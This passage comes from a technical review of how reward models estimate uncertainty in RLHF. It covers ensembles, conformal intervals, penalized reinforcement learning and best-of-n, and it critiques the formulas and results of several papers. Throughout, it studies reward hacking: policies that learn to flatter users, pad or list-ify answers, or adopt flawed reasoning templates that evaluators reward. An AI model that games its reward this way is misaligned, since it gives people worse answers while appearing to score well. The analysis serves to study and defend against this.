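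*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that gives four responses to most prompts, only one of them correct. The study used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two candidates and normally gives each response a probability of being best proportional to the exponential of its score. Thies and colleagues pooled the probabilities for all four positions and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) in ten bins. Better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics and instruction following because a small slip makes the whole answer wrong.

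As with any ECE, a model could score zero here without telling good responses from bad, by giving each of the four responses a probability of 25%. The formula in the paper's appendix also divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores without first taking exponentials. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so this formula can give probabilities below 0 or above 1. If the reported ECEs come from this formula, they do not measure the calibration of the models' margins.

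Training can lower calibration error and raise accuracy together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter baseline had an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 70% on RewardBench. After it was trained as a probabilistic reward model, the figures were 10.6% and 81%, and after a further training step they were 5.2% and 91%. These ECEs come from sorting responses into bad, normal and good, while those in *RewardUQ* come from pairs, so the two sets are not comparable.

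### Why held-out calibration can fail once the policy moves

Suppose a reward model gives many responses a score of 0.8, meaning that each has an 80% chance of being right. Of these responses, 90% are ordinary and right 87% of the time, while the other 10% flatter the user and are right only 17% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.80, so the reward model looks perfectly calibrated at this score. If half of the responses with this score were flattering, the score would still be 0.8, but only 52% would be right, or 17% if all of them were flattering.

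Training can produce this shift even though both kinds of response earn the same reward. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and the starting policy earns 0.8 on them with ordinary answers 18% of the time. The other half are hard, and it earns 0.8 on them 2% of the time, always by flattery. Every other response scores 0.2. This gives the mix of 90% ordinary and 10% flattering responses among those that score 0.8. The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of scoring 0.8 rather than 0.2 by exp(0.6/β), which is about 403 when β = 0.1. Responses scoring 0.8 rise to 99% on easy prompts and 89% on hard ones. Flattering responses now make up 47% of those that score 0.8, and only 54% of responses with that score are right.

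Temperature scaling on fresh labels could lower the stated 80% to 54%, but the new figure would be right on average only until the mix of ordinary and flattering responses changed again. A reward model calibrated at the response level would give ordinary responses 87% and flattering ones 17%, and would stay calibrated if the mix changed.

More comparisons from the old policy may not produce such a model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to covariate shift, a change in the inputs, combined with a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training fits the reward model most closely where the data are dense, so the best fit for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's, even with unlimited training data.

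### Reward models that agree until optimization begins

Eisenstein and colleagues examined how much reward models can differ when they perform similarly on held-out data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a source.

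The 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy. At the largest size, accuracy on the Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. This alone would be harmless if the top few responses were equally good. More worryingly, each model scored its own pick higher than the other models did, and the gap was much larger for models from a different pretraining run. Picking the highest-scoring response always produces some gap, but that does not explain why the pretraining run mattered so much. Larger models had the gap too. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses also diverged, especially when the KL coefficient was low.

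These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model makes an ensemble too uniform. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest reward models, Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n beat summaries from the starting policy 90% of the time for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model judged the summaries, but it was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their mistakes.

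They therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. The pretraining ensemble was significantly better than the fine-tuning ensemble on Reddit summaries, but not on assistant responses. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did. The ensembles helped only a little on factual consistency.

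Most of the ensembles' benefit seems to come from averaging the scores, not from using their variance. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score made little difference, although this and other cautious rules did slightly better for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

Pretraining ensembles still failed when their members had learned the same bad habit. The researchers found five such habits by inspecting policies after reinforcement learning:

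- On the assistant task, about half of the responses became lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied much longer sequences from the post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which removes opportunities for factual errors.

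If every reward model in an ensemble favors lists, the ensemble gives a list a high score with low variance. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where small differences between the models change the result, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in dropout and other methods whose uncertainty estimates do not grow with distance from the training data.

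### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Later work supports this limit and states it more exactly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. For J members with independent individual errors of equal variance,

variance of the average's error = shared variance + individual variance / J,

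expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1)/J.

The second formula does not include the shared variance. For five members with a shared variance of 0.5 and an individual variance of 1, the average's error has a variance of 0.7, and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the policy moves to responses where the shared variance is 2 and the individual variance is 0.1, the error variance rises to 2.02 while disagreement falls to 0.08. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement would then almost vanish as the errors grew.

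Adding members to an ensemble doesn't help much either. If the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.5, five members reduce the error variance as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and 20 as much as 1.9, and the equivalent stays below 2 however many are added.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the ensemble members' scores can recover their shared error without further assumptions. If a response's true quality were one point higher and every member's error one point lower, the scores would not change. Only outside evidence, such as human labels or an exact check of the answer, can distinguish the two cases. A single stronger reward model is an imperfect substitute because its own random errors look like errors the whole ensemble shares. This distorts measurements against a gold reward model when they are used to learn about true human preferences. Two outside measures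 with independent errors would remove the distortion.

Experiments with language models as judges support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school mathematics with rewards from several evaluators. The rewards were smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had found templates of bad reasoning that most evaluators endorsed.

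Averaging an ensemble of reward models can still help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the gold reward on the starting policy's responses, the gains from optimizing it carry over to the gold reward. Averaging brings the ensemble closer to the gold reward to the extent that its members' errors differ.

### Conformal intervals when the policy changes

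Conformal prediction does not rely on disagreement, but it assumes that new responses are exchangeable with held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new one is equally likely. Suppose a developer knows the reward model's errors on 99 held-out responses and extends each interval above and below the score by the 90th smallest error. If the new response is exchangeable with the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the interval covers the true value at least 90% of the time. This argument fails if the new response comes from a policy that has learned to flatter, because the error is then more likely to be among the largest.

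In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out that the method of Pan and colleagues does not explicitly correct for this. They use weighted conformal prediction, which weights each held-out example by how much more or less common its kind has become. In the flattery example, the flattering share rose from 10% to 47%, so each held-out flattering response would get a weight of about 4.7 and each ordinary one about 0.58. The correction requires no new labels, but it reduces precision, so that 100 weighted responses are worth about 39 unweighted ones.

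Weighting cannot correct for kinds of response that are missing from the held-out data. It also assumes that the features used to compute the weights have the same relation to the truth as before. Lee and colleagues compute the weights from a compact summary of a judge's assessment, and at each step they train a classifier to distinguish the current policy's summaries from the original ones. If the summary contained only the score, ordinary and flattering responses scored 0.8 would get the same weight, and the correction would miss the fall from 80% right to 54%. Weights based on the full text would not hide this difference, but they are much harder to estimate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that practical use has been held back because such weights are difficult to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces.

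Policy training also causes more than one shift. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes the standard weighted method as a correction for a single, fixed change in the inputs. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy changes at every step, partly in response to the intervals. Researchers have extended the weights to handle such feedback over one or several rounds. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) treats the related problem of estimating an interval for the outcome before the new policy has acted. The change of policy then alters the relation between input and outcome, so the weights have to account for how each policy acts.

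Online conformal methods widen their prediction intervals after recent ones miss the true value and narrow them after recent ones cover it. They don't need an estimate of how the policy has changed, but they do need true labels for the current policy's responses, and they can't correct for a change until it has caused errors. They restore coverage only on average over time, so it can still be too low for flattering responses.

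Fresh labels can also correct the reward model itself. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models about once a week with comparisons of newer policies' responses. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive variant for a model that predicts how well proposed improvements to language models will work. Between segments of training, the system carries out some of the current policy's highly rated proposals and adds the real results to the records it uses for predictions. This concentrates labels where optimization is most likely to have found errors. Calibration can also persist as the policy changes. The reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) remained calibrated on the policy's own answers over 100 training steps.

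### Process reward models and a change of policy

A process reward model scores a partial solution by the probability that continuing from it will lead to a correct final answer. This probability depends on which policy continues the solution. If a strong policy would finish a half-written proof correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, a score of 0.8 is right for the first and 30 percentage points too high for the second. Both policies start from the same text, so weighting the held-out texts cannot correct this error.

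*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that leading process reward models often overestimated the chance of success. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error into two terms:

score − success rate of the new policy = (score − success rate of the old policy) + (success rate of the old policy − success rate of the new policy).

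One study trained a process reward model on visual reasoning problems. When the policy stayed the same, the reward model's errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were substantially larger on an unfamiliar geometry dataset. The study then used a weaker model with 2 billion parameters to continue each partial solution 16 times, and compared its success rate with the reward model's score. The reward model's scores were too high on average, even on familiar problems, where the change of policy is the most likely cause. The bias was larger on an unfamiliar dataset, but the reward model's own errors may have contributed there.

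Qiao and colleagues correct for both terms with an ensemble. A small network learns how to weight the members for each partial solution, and a second step shifts weight toward the members with lower scores. This reduced the average ECE across four benchmarks from 0.257 to 0.186, which is still high. The second step lowers the scores regardless of the new policy. By the same formula, if the new policy were better at finishing solutions, the old scores would already be too low, and lowering them would add to the error.

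Recalibrating on the new policy's own continuations can correct errors in either direction. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) fits a full distribution of success probabilities to these continuations and generally improves calibration, including on harder competition problems. But recalibration depends on how well the original model ranks partial solutions, and it cannot recover meaningful uncertainty when that model's signals are unreliable.

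## How does wrong uncertainty mislead penalized reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. To counter this, many researchers subtract an uncertainty penalty from each score and train the policy on the result. The penalty helps only if the estimated uncertainty is larger where scores are too high. The policy still learns to produce an overrated response if the estimated uncertainty for it is low, and it learns to avoid a good response if the estimate is too high.

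### Where the penalty comes from

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the penalty by imagining an opponent who tries to make each response look bad. The reward model supplies a distribution p of possible rewards for the response instead of a single score. The opponent may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

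pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q, p)].

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β), which moves weight toward low rewards, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this choice gives

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over p. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β).

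The usual rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases of this formula. A very large β penalizes changes to p so heavily that the result is the mean score. As β approaches zero, the opponent can change p with almost no penalty, and the result approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. The variance-penalized rule, mean − λ × variance, is exact for a normal distribution if λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, it keeps only the first two terms of a longer series.

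The missing terms matter when β is small. Suppose four members of an ensemble score a response 3 and the fifth scores it 0, so the mean is 2.4 and the variance is 1.8.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −6.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule scores the response far below the lowest of the five members' scores, which no distribution over those scores could justify. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an ensemble of ten with two dissenting members.

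In this derivation β measures the opponent's freedom, while elsewhere it is the KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues use one number for both for simplicity, which fixes λ at 1/(2β), but the two need not be equal. Most researchers tune λ instead, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that this tuning may compensate for miscalibration. If every reported variance is four times too small, a λ four times larger cancels the error. A developer who keeps λ at 1/(2β) can't make this correction and needs variances on the right scale.

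### Which errors a larger λ can repair

Suppose β = 0.1, so that λ = 5. Response A has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A's penalized score is 2.0 − 5 × 0.04 = 1.8, and B's is 2.6 − 5 × 0.25 = 1.35, so A scores higher. The table shows what happens when the reported standard deviations are wrong. Its last column shows how the odds of B over A in the best policy compare with those in the starting policy.

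| Reported σ of A and B | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Odds of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 (correct) | 5 | 1.80 | 1.35 | divided by 90 |
| 0.1 and 0.25 | 5 | 1.95 | 2.29 | multiplied by 29 |
| 0.1 and 0.25 | 20 | 1.80 | 1.35 | divided by 90 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 5 | 1.80 | 2.55 | multiplied by 1,808 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 20 | 1.20 | 2.40 | multiplied by about 163,000 |

Halving both standard deviations makes B win, but raising λ to 20 restores the correct scores, much as retuning λ undoes a change in the scale of the scores. Reporting B's standard deviation as 0.1 causes an error that no λ can correct, because B then has both the higher mean and the lower variance, and a larger λ only widens its lead. Even the original λ is worse than no penalty here. Without a penalty, training would multiply the odds of B by 403, and with the penalty it multiplies them by more than four times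 as much.

Small ensembles often make this second kind of error. For normally distributed scores, the variance computed from K members has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for five members. It is still 32% for 20. In the example, B has a true variance of 0.25 but beats A whenever its reported variance is below 0.16. If everything else were correct, about 37% of five-member estimates would be that low. Because the error differs between responses, no choice of λ removes it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because the higher terms of the series are even harder to estimate.

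### Why penalize uncertainty at all?

If the goal is to maximize expected reward and the distribution of rewards is correct, there is no reason to penalize uncertainty. A response that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 has the same expected reward as one that is certain to be worth 2. Choosing the response with the highest mean doesn't introduce a bias either, as long as the mean takes account of everything the developer knows. The KL term doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on the reward.

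In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. They apply a Laplace approximation to the reward model's final layer and average each response's advantage over that layer's possible weights. The average equals the original advantage, so the policy update doesn't change.

Hahami and colleagues derive a Bayesian rule, μ + σ²/(2β), that adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. The rule treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, and averaging this exponential over the possible rewards gives extra weight to high ones. Uncertainty in a score can therefore justify a penalty, a bonus or neither, depending on the developer's goal.

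A developer may choose the penalty out of risk aversion, caring more about avoiding a harmful policy than about gaining an equally large improvement. The pessimistic formula is a standard measure of risk in finance, and on this view λ expresses a preference that data cannot correct. But the risk that matters is usually the risk to the policy's average reward, and independent errors partly cancel in an average. If a policy spreads evenly over 100 responses with independent errors, each with a variance of 0.25, the variance of its average reward is only 0.0025. A penalty on each response is still based on the full 0.25. It measures the policy's risk well only if the errors rise and fall together, as they would if the reward model overrated every list.

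A second defence of the penalty is that the reward model's distribution is wrong. In their overview of RLHF, Liu and colleagues treat reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, and add that adaptive optimization makes the problem harder. If the mean tends to be too high where the variance is large, subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores corrects a bias, so even a developer who is indifferent to risk has a reason to do it.

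*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly makes an assumption of this kind, that the expected size of the reward error stays below some increasing function of two uncertainties, the disagreement within an ensemble and the disagreement among annotators. This assumption would make scores with low uncertainty safe to optimize. It doesn't imply that uncertain scores are too high rather than too low, and an error that all the ensemble members share violates it. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models.

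A third argument is that the policy changes during training. Even if the reward model's means were unbiased for the starting policy's responses, they could be biased for a later policy's. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, argue that the KL term gives too little protection here. For a single response, that term depends on the ratio of the response's current probability to its starting probability. When the policy samples a poor response that still has a low probability, the ratio can be small or even below 1, so the KL term hardly discourages the response or even favours it. A good estimate of uncertainty would be high for such a response, because the training data contain few like it.

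Of these arguments, only risk aversion requires a calibrated spread of possible rewards. The other two require a signal that rises where the reward model overrates responses, which can be useful even if its numerical size is arbitrary. They also give no reason to penalize aleatoric uncertainty. If half of all readers love a joke and half dislike it, a reward model may estimate its average rating very precisely, and penalizing the disagreement would push the policy toward blander jokes without making the model's errors any harder to exploit.

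### Early experiments with penalized ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the ensemble rules in Gao and colleagues' set-up. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy answered general instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. The five reward models in each ensemble shared a pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

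In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensemble rules beat the average single reward model. The gold score rose by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it, though these percentages depend on the score's arbitrary zero point. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean score led to overoptimization, but selecting by the lowest score or with the variance penalty did not.

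They also trained policies for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With no KL term, using either the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL term with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that its final gold score was much lower.

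When the labels were clean, averaging the ensemble's rewards produced much of the gain. The variance penalty improved on the mean most clearly when the labels were noisy. Coste and colleagues' main results come from reward models with only 44 million parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues likewise saw a small benefit from cautious rules mostly in their smaller models. Coste and colleagues did not report whether the ensemble members disagreed more on the responses that the ensemble overrated.

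Their settings also suggest that practical values of λ are largely unrelated to the theoretical one. They found that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, and that a KL coefficient of β = 0.01 worked in PPO. If λ had to equal 1/(2β), it would be 50. The 0.5 and the 0.01 come from different optimization methods, but a hundredfold gap is hard to explain if the KL coefficient determines λ.

To make ensemble members disagree more usefully, Zhai and colleagues trained five sets of adapters on a shared language model and added a loss term that rewards differences between the adapters' weights. As a penalty, they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean score, whereas Coste and colleagues used the variance. They tested this on Reddit summaries with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a much smaller reward model and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Optimizing the ensemble's mean alone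 still led to clear overoptimization, but adding the penalty removed it across four random seeds. The penalized policy also scored lower on the reward model itself, as it should if the penalty works.

Their measurements show why the pattern of disagreement matters. With ordinary adapters, the ensemble's uncertainty rose steeply as the policy moved from a KL divergence of 0 to 50, so it was of little use for distinguishing good responses from those of an overoptimized policy at a divergence of 50 to 100. With more diverse adapters, the uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range, a pattern that changing λ could not produce with the ordinary adapters.

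The calibration figures that Zhai and colleagues report cannot explain the improvement. On summaries, the ECE was 0.481 for diverse adapters and 0.480 for ordinary ones. ECE also does not test the standard deviations that form the penalty. The reported values seem to come from sorting pairs into bins by the winner's score minus the loser's. In nearly every bin, the model would then rank either all the pairs correctly or all of them incorrectly, and the ECE would be close to 0.5 even for a well-calibrated model whose margins are small.

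### A penalty based on overlapping distributions

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2025) uses a single reward model with mean-and-variance heads, which give each response a distribution over scores. The model predicts which of two responses people prefer by averaging the sigmoid of their score difference over both distributions. A wider distribution makes the prediction less extreme, so training widens the distributions of pairs the model ranks wrongly and narrows those of pairs it ranks correctly.

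The penalty is λ × u, where u is the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of responses from earlier in the run. For two normal distributions,

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Overlap is an odd measure of uncertainty. Two responses with standard deviations of 1 and means 6 points apart have an overlap of 0.01, so a response with a spurious, extremely high score would receive almost no penalty. Also, u does not always rise with the standard deviation. If two responses have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 10, their overlap is 0.44. If both standard deviations were 1, the distributions would be identical and the overlap would be 1.

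It still did best in their experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue prompts and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The starting policy's answers beat GPT-4o's 14.6% of the time.

| Reward used in training | Step with the best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
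| Lowest score in the ensemble | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble mean − 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Overlap penalty, λ = 10 | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak, and the variance penalty improved on the ensemble mean by only 0.8 points. The table has no error ranges, so differences of a point or two may be noise. With λ = 0, the new model did about as well as an ordinary reward model, which suggests the gain came from the penalty. Penalizing the standard deviation directly did worse than penalizing the overlap.

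Sun and colleagues also tested whether their model's uncertainty changes when it should. As they flipped a growing share of the training labels, the uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong and then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. The model was also more uncertain on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary English chat. The five-member ensemble showed neither pattern clearly. But both tests compare whole datasets, so they don't show that uncertainty is higher for the overrated response when a policy has to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

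### A newer comparison with mixed results

Ono and colleagues compared a variance-penalized ensemble with Dr. GRPO without an uncertainty penalty. They measured how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | No uncertainty penalty | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
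| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The penalty made every summarization policy worse. On general instructions, training without the penalty lowered the win rate, while training with it left the win rate about the same. The penalty may have avoided that drop only because it kept the policies from changing much.

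The ensemble was weaker than those in earlier studies. It had three members, which gives a variance estimate with a relative standard error of 100%, and each member was small so that the total size matched the other methods. However, larger reward models did not help on Pythia 1B. Four of the six results for the penalized ensemble come from a single run. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

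SignCert-PO calculates how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move before a response's advantage changed sign, rather than estimating a variance. This distance, the radius, is the size of the advantage divided by how far the response's internal features are from the group average. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius. If ε = 0.15, a response with an advantage of 0.6 and a feature distance of 2 has a radius of 0.3, and the method halves its advantage. At a feature distance of 6, the radius is 0.1 and the multiplier is −0.5, so training makes the response less likely instead of more likely.

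SignCert-PO sets ε at a chosen percentile of the radii in each batch, so doubling every radius changes nothing, and only the relative differences between responses matter. It had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, including 60.0% on Pythia 1B, compared with 6.1% for the variance penalty. It did not replace the KL term, since training still collapsed at a KL coefficient of 0.001.

### What overstated uncertainty blocks

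Overstated uncertainty is a less conspicuous error. Suppose B's true standard deviation is 0.1 but the reward model estimates it as 0.5. B is better than A on average, yet its penalized score is 1.35, so training divides its odds by 90 when it should multiply them by 1,808. Lowering λ below 2.9 would raise B's score above A's, but it would also weaken the penalty on every response whose reward really is uncertain.

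This error is especially likely to affect new kinds of good answers. An uncertainty estimate that grows with distance from the training data will be high both for an original proof and for an original way of flattering the user. Some of that uncertainty is justified, but penalizing it discourages the policy from producing the responses that people would need to label to reduce it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too conservative about high-quality answers close to the training data, and that it limits exploration of unfamiliar answers, whether good or bad. Sun and colleagues found that λ = 50 kept the policy from exploring enough to learn a stable strategy. The penalty was too strong across all responses, and reducing λ to 10 fixed the problem.

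Adding training prompts does not necessarily correct overstated uncertainty. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a pessimistic form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. They use conformal prediction to find a range of plausible reward differences for each pair of responses, then optimize for the worst case in that range. They prove that, with a fixed amount of calibration data and fixed coverage levels, the ranges can introduce a bias that persists however many unlabelled examples the optimization uses. In their main test, the method ranked pairs correctly 66.6% of the time, against 66.5% for ordinary DPO. Penalized reinforcement learning is a different method, but it has the same weakness when its penalty uses a fixed, inflated variance, because sampling more responses does not shrink that variance.

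### Discounting doubtful scores within a GRPO group

Pan and colleagues apply uncertainty to the advantage instead of the score. Their method, UARM, starts from the conformal interval around each score and proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide the width of each response's interval by z, the normal quantile for the chosen coverage (1.645 for 90%), and square the result to get a noise variance.
2. Subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores. What remains is the signal variance, with a floor just above zero.
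3. Give each response a weight of signal variance / (signal variance + its own noise variance).
4. Multiply this weight by the response's distance from the group mean, divided by the square root of the signal variance.

The first step contains a scaling error. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre, so dividing its full width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation, and squaring that gives four times the variance. Earlier in the paper, Pan and colleagues define the half-width as the natural measure of uncertainty, but both the formula and the algorithm use the full width.

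Pan and colleagues' example of a brief tip, in which the good answer scores 8 and the bloated one scores 20, shows the effect. The four scores have a variance of about 44. The paper does not give interval widths, so suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 6 for the bloated answer and 1 for each of the other three.

| Method | Signal variance | Advantage of the good answer | Advantage of the bloated answer |
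|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | not used | −0.15 | +1.66 |
| UARM with the half-width | 34 | −0.17 | +0.92 |
| UARM with the full width, as published | 5 | −0.25 | +0.17 |

The published formula suppresses the bloated answer more strongly, which looks like an improvement in this case. But it also makes UARM discard nearly all the information from a group once the true noise variance averages more than a quarter of the variance of the scores. If the bloated answer's standard deviation were 7 instead of 6, the signal variance would fall to its floor and every advantage in the group would be close to zero, whereas with the half-width the signal variance would still be 31. UARM has no λ to offset the factor of four, so a global error changes training directly.

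The good answer's advantage stays negative in every row. UARM reduces the weight of the bloated answer's advantage but includes its score of 20 in the group mean, so training still pushes the policy away from the good answer. A mean that gave uncertain scores less weight could avoid this.

The intervals describe the spread of ratings that a response might receive, which includes disagreement among raters. Even if their width were correct, UARM would be wrong to treat this spread as measurement error in the score. If ratings of a response vary widely but the reward model has learned their median precisely, the score contains little error. UARM would still discount the score and subtract too much noise from the group's variance.

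Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but their results table includes no trained policies. It compares predicted scores with known ratings on three datasets, using only the half of the responses to which each method assigned the least uncertainty. UARM's scores explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance in those ratings, against 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best competing methods. These results support the claim that UARM's intervals help identify reliable scores on familiar kinds of response. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in online RLHF to future work.

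### Conservative DPO before online training

Some evidence against pessimism comes from keeping a policy close to its reference, rather than from penalizing uncertain rewards. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this kind of conservative training increases later reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version further with reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, using the mean score of three small reward models as the reward. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward score exceeded accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value. It rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

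The reinforcement learning stage had no uncertainty penalty, so these figures do not directly measure the effect of subtracting a variance from a score. They also do not isolate the effect of the DPO stage, because the KL penalty in the later stage grew with β too.

The measure of damage is also fragile. The difference between score and accuracy was negative most of the time, and in the run with the lowest β it reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would produce a number of that size, because the formula would then divide by only its tiny constant. Negative values count as no damage, so the low total for this run may be an artefact. With only three settings, a perfectly increasing order would occur by chance one time in six, which is too often to support the reported p < 0.05.

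Sahoo and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a larger β reduces the variety of the policy's responses, but the proof in their appendix shows the opposite, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions. Disagreement among the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the responses at larger β were closer to the reward models' training data. If that result holds up in a larger study, it would also be a concern for penalized training, because a penalty based on disagreement would fall most heavily on the responses closest to the data.

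## What must be calibrated for conservative best-of-n selection to work?

In best-of-n, the number of candidates determines how strongly we select for high scores. With simple assumptions about the reward model's errors, we can calculate how this selection affects a score and which mistakes in the uncertainty estimates lead to a worse choice.

### How selection inflates a score

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score adds independent normal noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores averages 3.55, which is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. As noted earlier, only half of any score is true quality on average, so the winner's true quality averages only 1.77.

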